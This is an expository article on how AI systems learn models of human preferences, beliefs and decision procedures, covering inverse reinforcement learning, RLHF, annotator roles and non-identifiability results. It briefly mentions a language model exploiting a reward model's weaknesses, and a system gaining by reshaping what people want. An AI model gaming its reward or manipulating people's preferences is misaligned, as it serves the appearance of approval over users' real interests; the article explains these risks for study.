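# Learning models of human preferences, beliefs and behaviour from human-provided data

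## What a model of a person is

Developers train AI systems on records of what people do, choose, say and label. To learn from these records, a system needs some model of those people, meaning an account, usually mathematical, of what they will do, what they believe and what they want. Formal models of human decision-making are much older than AI, and *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) traces them back almost 300 years. In machine learning, the subject has names including preference learning and reward learning. It is close to the centre of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to.

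An example shows what a model of a person has to contain. A woman sets out for lunch at a vegetarian café, but she stops at a doughnut shop on the way, buys a doughnut, and never reaches the café. She may like doughnuts better. She may have wanted to go to the café but believed it was closed. Or she may have wanted to go to the café, known it was open, and given in to temptation when she reached the doughnut shop. Her observed behaviour would be the same in all three cases.

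The example adapts one from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, who drew the walk of an agent called Alice on a simple map and asked people to explain it. Their map had two branches of the doughnut shop, and Alice passed up the nearer one. People who knew nothing else about her mostly wrote that she preferred the farther branch or had not known about the nearer one, and fewer mentioned temptation. In another experiment, people were told that Alice knew the area and saw two earlier walks that suggested she liked the café. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation for the same walk.

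### Preferences, beliefs, decision procedure and behaviour

Her preferences are what she wants. Researchers usually represent them with a reward function, R(s, a), which gives each action a in each situation s a number for how much she wants it. Suppose lunch at the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 6. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of events, here the whole walk. Economists speak of utility, as do Evans and colleagues. A fixed table of numbers is an idealisation. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) describes human values as hidden, dependent on context and liable to change over time.

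Probabilities represent her beliefs, with p(s) being the chance she gives to the world being in state s. When she observes o, Bayes' rule gives her new probabilities, p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s). Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the café is closed. From the corner she sees that its lights are off, which she expects at 90% of closed cafés and 10% of open ones. Closed and open now have equal weights, 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, so the chance that it is closed has risen to 50%. Walking on is now worth 5 to her on average and the doughnut is worth 6, so she buys the doughnut even though she prefers the café.

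The decision procedure, which some papers call a planner, turns preferences and beliefs into actions, and it includes the person's habits and mistakes. The simplest one calculates the expected return of every option and picks the best. Modelling temptation requires a different procedure, and Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is higher for more impatient people. With k = 1, the doughnut is worth 6/5 = 1.2 at the start of the walk, when it is four steps away, and the café is worth 10/7, about 1.4, at six steps away, so she heads for the café. At the shop door the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 10/3, about 3.3, so she goes in, although her reward function and beliefs have not changed. A second agent in the paper, Beth, has similar preferences and the same impatience, but she foresees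 what will happen at the door and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

Finally, the model of her behaviour is a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability that she takes action a in situation s. The recorded walk is one sample from this policy, which also covers situations nobody has recorded, such as when it rains or the doughnut shop has moved.

If D is the decision procedure, the four parts are related by π = D(R, p). Ho and Griffiths call a calculation from goals and beliefs to predicted actions a forward model, and a calculation from actions back to goals and beliefs an inverse model. The inverse calculation is harder because different combinations of R, p and D can produce the same π, so behaviour alone does not determine preferences. People can also easily mistake a model that predicts actions well for one that infers goals and beliefs correctly. Evans and colleagues describe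 a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

### The data

Such models are built from several kinds of records. A demonstration shows a person doing the task, for instance writing a good answer to a question. A comparison records which of two options was preferred by an annotator, someone who judges outputs to produce training data. A rating gives a single output a score, and a label puts it in a category such as "harmful". A correction shows what a person changed in an output or an action. Logs of purchases, clicks and reading record choices people made for their own purposes. Rubrics and written principles state what a good answer should contain.

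*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which could reflect a taste for correct, long or cautious answers. As in the doughnut problem, an annotator who cared only about accuracy but thought Zuma was still in office might well have chosen the first.

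### The Boltzmann-rational model

To work back from choices to preferences, researchers need a decision procedure simple enough to invert. Most of them use the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. For two options A and B, with values u(A) and u(B), it gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

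where β, the rationality parameter, says how reliably the person picks the better option. Set β = 1 and let A be worth 1 more than B. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the person picks A with probability 1/1.37, or 73%. If A is worth 2 more, the figure is 88%. With β = 0 it is 50% whatever the options are worth, and as β grows the person comes close to never choosing the worse one. With more than two options, each one's probability is proportional to exp(βu).

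In statistics, the two-option formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict who will win from the gap between two players' points.

Only the difference u(A) − u(B) enters the formula, so adding 5 to every value changes no prediction. Liu and colleagues therefore advise interpreting a learned reward only through the comparisons and rankings it implies. The same comparisons can also come from either a careful person with a mild preference or a careless person with a strong one, because a value difference of 1 with β = 2 gives the same 88% as a difference of 2 with β = 1. Researchers usually fix β at 1, so that the scale of the values reflects both the person's care and the strength of the preference.

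The formula can also be used backwards, to infer the woman's preferences from her choices. Suppose an observer at first thinks it equally likely that the café is worth 1 more to her than the doughnut and that the doughnut is worth 1 more, with β = 1. After she buys one doughnut, the observer is 73% confident that she prefers doughnuts. Each further doughnut multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so after three the odds are 20 to 1, or 95%. If she actually prefers the café and is giving in to temptation each time, the observer is wrong and becomes more confident with every purchase. The Boltzmann-rational model is false of people because it allows only for random mistakes, and people make many mistakes that go the same way every time.

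How much this matters depends on what else the model allows. Evans and colleagues tested a case with three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at a café. Using a model that allowed only random slips, they inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Using one that also allowed for temptation, they found a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, partly because it had taken a long way round to get there. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% (±7 points) judged that the agent preferred the café. This near-even split is only weak evidence that the richer model matches human intuition, but it does count against the rule that people value most whatever they choose most often.

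### Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Kalman posed a version of the problem for control engineering in 1964, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave it the form that later work adopted: given optimal behaviour, find the reward function. They described the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, which is large and includes a reward of zero everywhere, since that makes every policy optimal. To choose among them, they preferred the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which they could compute by linear programming. Evans and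 colleagues use a Bayesian version that keeps many candidates and gives each a probability, P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ), where θ combines the person's reward function, beliefs, impatience and randomness. The reason to infer a reward function instead of just copying the behaviour is that it is often much more compact than the policy it explains, especially where the task involves planning. Every version needs an assumption about how reward and policy relate (the decision procedure), as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains.

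Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually learns its reward function from comparisons. Its modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted and trained to score well on a reward model; contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred; and the reward model, a neural network, learned to predict their answers through the Boltzmann-rational formula with β fixed at 1. The reward model's training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's answer, which is 0.31 if it assigned that answer 73% and 1.31 if it assigned 73% to the other one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at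 random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The contractors needed three to five seconds for a comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours for a task. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

Liu and colleagues describe the method's three standard stages for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations. They then fit a reward model to comparisons between pairs of answers. Finally, they train the language model to maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned version. They include the penalty because a language model that drifts too far can exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of giving better answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and fits the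 language model directly to the comparisons.

Standard RLHF includes only some of the four parts. The reward model represents preferences and the formula represents the decision procedure, but nothing represents beliefs. The calculation assumes that annotators know what each answer is worth. If they are wrong about who governs South Africa, training encodes their mistake in the reward function as a preference.

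### Where human judgement enters training

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for treating alignment as a problem about people. Its authors, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argue that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data and learning preferences to auditing finished systems and supervising them in use. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, agree that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

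People still decide what to reward, even though developers now train on rewards that no annotator gives. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers two sources of such rewards: labels produced by another AI system, and automatic checks of mathematical answers or running code. Both reduce the number of human labels. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even in mathematics and coding, where checking is easiest, a check can determine whether an answer is right, but someone has to decide how much correctness should count relative to style, consistency or length. When an AI system does the labelling, it often works from principles or rubrics, which somebody has to get right.

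Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with context. People hold different values and dispute them. Their limited attention restricts how much material they can get through. They are poor at counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened otherwise). They also cannot verify work beyond their expertise. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the same institute, AISI, illustrates this last bottleneck with judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run.

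Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-relevant questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Without help, panels of three raters gave the right answer 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for the AI model Sonnet. They chose tasks that are hard for AI models, so the results are weak evidence about everyday annotation, but oversight depends on judgements of this kind.

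The bottlenecks affect different parts of the model of a person. Missing expertise affects beliefs, as when a judge wants code that runs but is wrong about which code does. Bias and fatigue affect the decision procedure. In both cases, researchers may still be able to recover a reward function if they can model the error. Contested values are harder to handle because annotators who want different things don't share a single reward function.

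## Deciding what to learn and the training objective

Developers have to decide what a system should learn from people before they can say which records contain mistakes. They might want it to act as people do, to predict which answers people will judge better, or to work out what people want and believe. Each choice has its own training objective, a number that training minimizes.

### Three objectives

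To imitate people, a system adjusts its policy π to minimise

L(π) = −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where aᵢ is the action a person took in situation sᵢ, and the sum runs over all the records. This is the same as maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions. Suppose the woman who likes the café passes the doughnut shop on ten days and buys a doughnut on seven. A policy that gives buying a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 6.1, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 7.6. With enough data, minimising the loss yields a policy that takes each action as often as the person does, mistakes included. Language models start out this way, with the next word of a text as the action.

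To predict judgements, a system fits a reward model r to comparison data by minimising the cross-entropy

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred, yᵢ⁻ is the other answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1. Minimising the loss yields rewards whose differences match how often annotators pick each answer. If 70% of them prefer A to B, the gap settles at log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

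To infer preferences and beliefs, a system uses Bayes' rule, as Evans and colleagues did, to compute a posterior over the reward function R, the beliefs p and the decision procedure D together:

P(R, p, D | data) ∝ P(R, p, D) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R, p, D)

The prior, P(R, p, D), is the plausibility of a combination before any data is seen, and the product measures how well that combination predicts the recorded actions. Minimising the negative logarithm of the right-hand side gives only the most probable combination.

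The negative logarithm of the product is the imitation loss of the policy D(R, p), so the records can change the odds between two explanations only if the explanations predict different actions. Suppose an observer thinks the woman is three times as likely to prefer doughnuts as to prefer the café and give in to temptation. If both explanations predict a doughnut on 70% of days, the odds are still three to one after a million lunches. Proofs of non-identifiability make this precise.

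### The easy goal inference problem

Richer data may not be enough to infer what a person wants. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, considered a case with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out the practical obstacles, but he thought it was still wide open.

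His argument starts from what the system is for. The table is enough if the system only has to match the person, but to do better it must depart from the table somewhere, and it needs an account of the person's mistakes to know where. In the table, the woman buys a doughnut when she reaches the shop door. A system ordering lunch for her should order the doughnut if that is what she wants, and lunch from the café if she was giving in to temptation. Asking her is not enough by itself, because her answers are already in the table. If she says she wishes she had gone to the café, the system still has to decide whether to go by what she says or what she does.

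Developers normally choose between models by their accuracy, but accuracy can't separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, since a perfectly accurate model of their behaviour reproduces both. The model of the person's errors is therefore, in Christiano's words, "the main affair". He doubted that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also doubted that every question about what a person "really" wants has an answer. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimises might be reproductive success, which isn't what developers hope to learn.

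This is an argument that a system needs assumptions, and some assumptions work. Christiano accepted that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally, but he did not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company. People also infer each other's goals fairly well every day, so they must have some usable account of mistakes. Problems arise when a system relies on such an account in situations where nobody can tell whether the account is right.

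Imitation avoids the problem because it doesn't require sorting good decisions from bad ones, but it provides no principled way to improve on the person. A perfect imitator of the woman buys doughnuts on seven days in ten, whatever she would rather do, although it may still be useful because it is faster and cheaper than she is. The same limit applies to networks trained to predict behaviour, however accurate they become. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had learned from them. But the rules of Go define who has won, and nobody has written down an equivalent standard for choosing lunch, let alone for making decisions about a city.

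A system trained to predict people's judgements can outperform those people at the task. For example, the contractors who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip only had to recognise one, not perform it. But the system still learns their errors of judgement, and correcting those again requires a model of their mistakes.

### The statistical case against learning from observation

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that developers should rely less on observed behaviour. They distinguish empirical alignment, where the target is what people have been seen to do, from prescriptive alignment, where the target is a set of principles stated in advance. They object mainly to building observed behaviour into a model during training, because the biases in that behaviour are then hard to separate from everything else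 the model has learned.

Many of those biases do not shrink as the dataset grows. People who agree to take part differ from people who refuse, and some annotators tend to agree with whatever they read or pick the first option on the list. Collecting a million comparisons from such a group measures its habits very precisely without making the data more representative of the people the system will serve. The system can also change how people respond, since people who have read a chatbot's earlier answers may judge the next one against them.

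Nearly everyone agrees that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, yet experiments repeatedly find people who choose C over A. A reward model can't represent such a cycle. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Rodemann and colleagues recommend preventing cycles by having the system infer which preferences follow from each answer and never ask about those pairs. This guarantees a consistent ranking, but a mistake in an early answer then spreads to pairs that the person never judges.

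Their case study compares DoubleExp and contrastive search, two ways of picking each next word from the probabilities that GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model, assigns. DoubleExp produced text statistically closer to human writing, scoring 87.2 against 82.8 on a measure of similarity. Contrastive search did better on a measure built from stated criteria, coherence and lack of repetition, scoring 89.7 against 82.2. Human evaluators preferred contrastive search, 66% to 34% for coherence and 59% to 41% for fluency.

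This result is better evidence against imitation than for prescriptive alignment, though Rodemann and colleagues count it as a win for the latter. People did not like the most human-like text best, but their judgements, which are themselves observed behaviour, decided which text was better. If the evaluators had preferred DoubleExp, the stated criteria would have looked wrong. Principles can constrain the data, as the rule against circles does, but developers still need people's reactions to find out whether they chose good principles.

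### Preferences or norms

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the more basic objection that preferences would be the wrong target even if a system could infer them perfectly. The "preferentist" approach they describe holds that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences, and that a system aligned with many people satisfies their preferences added together. The approach is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers on value alignment, found that most never define values and use preferences in their place.

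One argument against representing preferences with a reward function is that preferences can be incomplete. Under a reward function, either one of two options is better or they are tied. But someone may have to choose between a job abroad and staying near an ailing parent. If the two options were tied, a slightly higher salary would decide the choice. For many people it would not, because they have no fixed rate of exchange between career and family, and any rate a system assigned them would be invented.

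Preferences also change. When the change comes from learning, as when the woman finds out that the café is open after all, a system can aim at what the person would want if better informed. But people also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or deliberately take up a new way of life, and more information does not determine whether their old or new preferences should count. A system that satisfies whatever people want at the moment could even gain by making them want things that are easier to provide. Fixing the target in advance does not solve the problem either, because the target can become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that RLHF and direct preference optimisation train on a snapshot from the day of data collection.

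Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with norms that suit its role and that its stakeholders negotiate. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, which does not presume to know what the user wants. When the user faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options without deciding which is best. It gives the user's values more weight than a passing request, and it may refuse to help harm someone else. They argue that RLHF already works roughly like this, whatever its developers call it, because an annotator who is asked which answer is more helpful applies a standard of helpfulness, even if they want neither answer. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

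Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that negotiation can produce harmful norms if the parties hold harmful values. Where bribery is normal, an assistant that follows local norms would help arrange bribes. They propose a fixed minimum standard instead, with competence as the goal and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how a system may pursue it. Such an assistant could draft a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial. A practical advantage is that developers can check much of the standard against forecasting scores or clinical outcomes instead of people's approval. But someone has to choose the standard, and people will dispute that choice too.

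Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a partial answer by asking for agreement among all relevant stakeholders, including those who lose from bribery, but this makes agreement hard to reach. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* describes reaching agreement as resource-intensive and slow, and proposes that AI systems approximate what the parties would have agreed to. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that communities without the institutions to run such a process may get worse results from it.

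Norms are still the better description of what an assistant should follow, but an assistant trained to follow them still needs a model of people. A system that approximates an agreement has to predict what people would accept. A system that learns norms from examples has to separate the norm from the other things people did, and *Reading the Room* (2026) found that language models have a marked tendency to copy behaviour that is not part of any norm. Annotators can also be as wrong about whether an answer is helpful as about whether it is enjoyable.

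### What an annotator's label stands for

Whether a label is wrong depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under evidence, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, they decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

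Suppose a user asks a chatbot which word a rapper uses in a chorus, and the chatbot prints a slur in full. Ten annotators answer the question "Is this response offensive?" Three say yes and seven say no. The chatbot's designers think it is offensive.

Under extension, the seven have made errors, and the designers can simply overrule them. The training label is "offensive".

As evidence of what the community thinks, none of the ten honest answers is an error. The mistake to look for is in the group: if half the community would take offence, a panel in which only 30% do is a bad sample. The training label is a proportion, 0.3 if the panel is sound. (Had the question been whether a stated drug dose was safe, a wrong answer would be an error however many annotators gave it.)

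When the panel has authority over the label, disagreeing with the designers or the rest of the public is not an error either. Errors can still come from a misclick, a misread question, an unrepresentative panel, or an annotator using "offensive" in a sense nobody would recognise. If the panel decides by majority, the training label is "not offensive", and the designers have to accept it.

Real projects differ in the same way. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

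Coyne thinks that many projects mix the roles without noticing. A developer who wants to know what a community finds offensive, but drops annotators who disagree with the staff, discards the information the project was meant to collect. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own standards. If annotators choose differently, their disagreement looks like carelessness even when they all answered carefully. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, though he has not tested it.

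Coyne proposes collecting judgements separately for each quality and choosing the raters' role to suit it. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds cheerful or neutral. Judgements about drug doses should come from people who know about drugs, and judgements about offensiveness from a sample of the community. He argues that a representative panel with real authority should decide whether the chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. Developers would then have several reward signals to weight. Coyne leaves the weighting open, noting that it is itself a judgement that could come from designers, evidence or a panel.

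## What human behaviour can and cannot reveal

Even when developers have decided what a label means, several models of the person may fit the same labels. A model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Reward functions are almost never identifiable, but this is often harmless because the same actions are optimal under all the reward functions that fit the data.

### Harmless ambiguity

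*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether ambiguity about the reward function matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every reward function that fits the data would lead the system to the same decisions.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number passes the test. Lunch at the café may be worth 10 and a doughnut 6, or 20 and 12, and the same policy is best either way. Potential shaping also passes. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 3 at a street corner on the woman's walk and 0 everywhere else. Reaching the corner adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to her reward. Leaving it subtracts 3 one step later,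 which the delay shrinks to 2.7. The two cancel on every walk through the corner, and other walks get neither. Whatever numbers Φ assigns, the total reward for every course of events from the same starting point shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Economists who study sequences of choices had proved a version of this limit by 2002, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

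Comparison data can reveal more than demonstrations. If annotators follow the Boltzmann-rational model exactly, with a known β, how often they choose one option over another reveals the difference in value between the two. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough such comparisons between whole trajectories determine the return of every trajectory, up to a single constant added to all of them.

Annotators who never make mistakes reveal less about the strength of their preferences than annotators who sometimes do. Someone who always picks the café over the doughnut and the doughnut over nothing might value them at 10, 6 and 0, or at 10, 4 and 0. A system choosing between a certain doughnut and a 50% chance of the café, worth 5, should pick the doughnut only if the first set of values is right. Random mistakes help because they become rarer as the difference in value between two options grows,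 but the inferred differences will be wrong if mistakes don't become rarer in exactly the way the formula assumes.

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also be harmful in another, which matters because a main reason to infer preferences is to predict what people will do under new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that economists could not learn from past data what a lower tax would do. Instead, they inferred buyers' preferences under the old tax and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

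Suppose the café is open on 90% of days, and walking there is worth 10 to the woman if it is open and nothing if it is closed. The walk is then worth 9 on average. She would behave the same way if she didn't care about lunch and simply enjoyed the walk, valuing it at 9. If the café starts closing on half of all days, the walk is worth only 5 to her if she goes for lunch, so she would rather have the doughnut, worth 6, but it is still worth 9 if she goes for the walk itself. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on an action's outcome, behaviour in the old environment places no limit on the average reward of an action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Records of behaviour in several environments reduce the problem.

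### When the decision procedure is unknown

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. The observer knows the person's complete policy π and must find a reward function R and a decision procedure D such that D(R) = π. The decision procedure includes the person's beliefs, habits and mistakes.

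Suppose the woman picks the café when she orders lunch from her desk and either meal would arrive equally soon, but picks the doughnut when she is at the door of the doughnut shop. One sensible explanation is temptation, modelled by the discounting described earlier. The table lists this explanation alongside three that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

| Explanation | Rewards at her desk (café, doughnut) | Rewards at the door (café, doughnut) | Decision procedure |
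|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | 10, 6 | 10, 6 | Divide each value by 1 plus its delay and pick the highest |
| Indifferent to everything | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Pick the café at the desk and the doughnut at the door, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy for exactly these acts | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Pick the highest immediate reward |
| Perverse | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Pick the lowest immediate reward |

All four explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but a system that buys her lunch would act differently under each. If she was tempted, it should order from the café in both places. If she is indifferent, it can buy any lunch or none. If she is greedy for exactly these acts, it should copy her and can never improve on her choices. If she is perverse, it should bring her a doughnut at her desk and café food at the shop door.

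Any reward function can be made to fit her behaviour in the same way, because there is always a decision procedure that ignores the reward and outputs her policy. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since the three degenerate explanations can each be extended to cover every new choice.

How badly could a system do if it acted without knowing her reward function? Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by regret, the best achievable expected return minus the return the system's own policy π achieves:

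Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

They use a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for systems that receive corrupted rewards. For every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible, because no policy can do well under both a reward function and its negative. If returns are measured by R, the system's regret under R is the best possible return minus its own, and its regret under −R is its own return minus the worst possible. These add up to the difference between the best and worst returns, which is the largest regret possible under either function, so at least one of them must be half that or more.

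If two lunches are each worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which comes from serving a lunch worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A system that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in that case, whichever lunch is the good one. A system that always serves the same lunch could have a regret of 2.

This worst-case bound applies to a system that treats every reward function as a real possibility, including one under which the woman wants to go hungry. Nobody would build such a system on purpose, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasons for dismissing the absurd reward functions cannot come from the data.

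### Why simplicity may not help

The usual way around theorems like this is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann use the standard formal measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

Their argument starts from the fact that applying D to R, which is one short operation, produces the policy for any pair (D, R) that fits the behaviour. So no pair can be much shorter than the policy. The degenerate explanations consist of the policy plus a few lines of code. The greedy one, for example, adds only a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and a search for the highest reward. The lengths of all three degenerate explanations are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible.

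We also can't use simplicity to determine whether the woman wants something or wants to avoid it. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation, and have the decision procedure reverse the signs back before it uses them, the behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer. But the café is now worth −10 and the doughnut −6, so a system that relied on this explanation would steer her away from the café.

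The argument also requires the sensible explanation to be longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture and argue for it informally. A sensible explanation has to specify what counts as a mistake in every situation, and how large the mistake is. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation would have to divide each price into preference and bias. People disagree about such divisions across and within cultures, and even with their own earlier judgements, so the explanation has to contain choices that the policy does not determine.

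The weakest part of the argument is its appeal to the complexity of human biases. Any program that predicts human behaviour has to reproduce those biases, so their complexity counts against every explanation equally, and only the extra length needed to label them as biases matters. If people really do act by wanting things and planning imperfectly to get them, the shortest program that predicts their behaviour might contain the sensible explanation, and the degenerate ones, built on top of it, would be slightly longer. The proofs do not exclude this. Perhaps a bigger obstacle is that brains may not divide neatly into a part that wants and a part that plans. The shortest program would then have many parts, and somebody would still have to decide which to call preferences and which to call errors.

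The result also depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible explanation could be the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. But a language with short expressions for hunger, temptation and regret would also be reasonable for describing people, and it would favour different explanations. Choosing such a language requires prior assumptions about what people are like. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make Occam's razor pick out the sensible explanation either, although for two of the three degenerate explanations the proof then needs a decision procedure that can read the program computing the rewards.

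Assuming that the observer knows the woman's whole policy makes the result stronger, though it may seem unrealistic. If the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows everything she will do, a smaller set of records cannot remove it. With few records, an explanation that involves goals may well predict new choices better than a list of past ones, but the same explanation with all the signs reversed predicts them equally well.

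The premise that there is no other evidence is easier to attack. Evidence about what happens inside people's heads might escape the theorem, though what they say about their wishes does not, because the policy, like Christiano's table, already includes it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a full house and calls after her opponent, Bob, has been betting with great confidence. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites.

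If the player were a computer program, its code might show whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if a variable called "chance of winning" actually represents that chance. With a human brain, researchers would first have to find out what each pattern of activity means. Watching the player when she knows Bob's cards would be easier, but the observer must still assume that she then plays sensibly towards some goal.

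### The same problem for beliefs

The poker player's case is hard partly because an observer knows neither her beliefs nor her wishes. This difficulty arises even for people who maximise expected utility and make no mistakes, a case economists have studied separately.

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and rates the harm of a soaking at 10. Leaving her umbrella at home then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she takes it if carrying it is less of a nuisance than that. Her neighbour thinks the chance of rain is 50% but rates the harm of a soaking at only 4, so his expected harm is also 0.5 × 4 = 2. An observer who gave them increasingly heavy umbrellas would see both stop carrying one at the same weight. The observer could infer the probability times the harm from their choices, but not either number separately.

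In general, choices alone don't determine what a person believes. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes the case of two possible states of the world, where for any probability strictly between 0 and 1 assigned to one state, some utility function yields exactly the observed choices. Multiplying the utility of each outcome by the original probability of its state and dividing by the new one gives such a function, because every expected value stays the same.

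The standard solution is to assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, so that a bet reveals a belief. If the woman would pay at most £2 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, she thinks the chance of rain is 20%. But if a pound is worth twice as much to her when it rains, because she will need a taxi, the same £2 implies a chance of only 11%. Someone who sees only the bet cannot tell which of these she believes.

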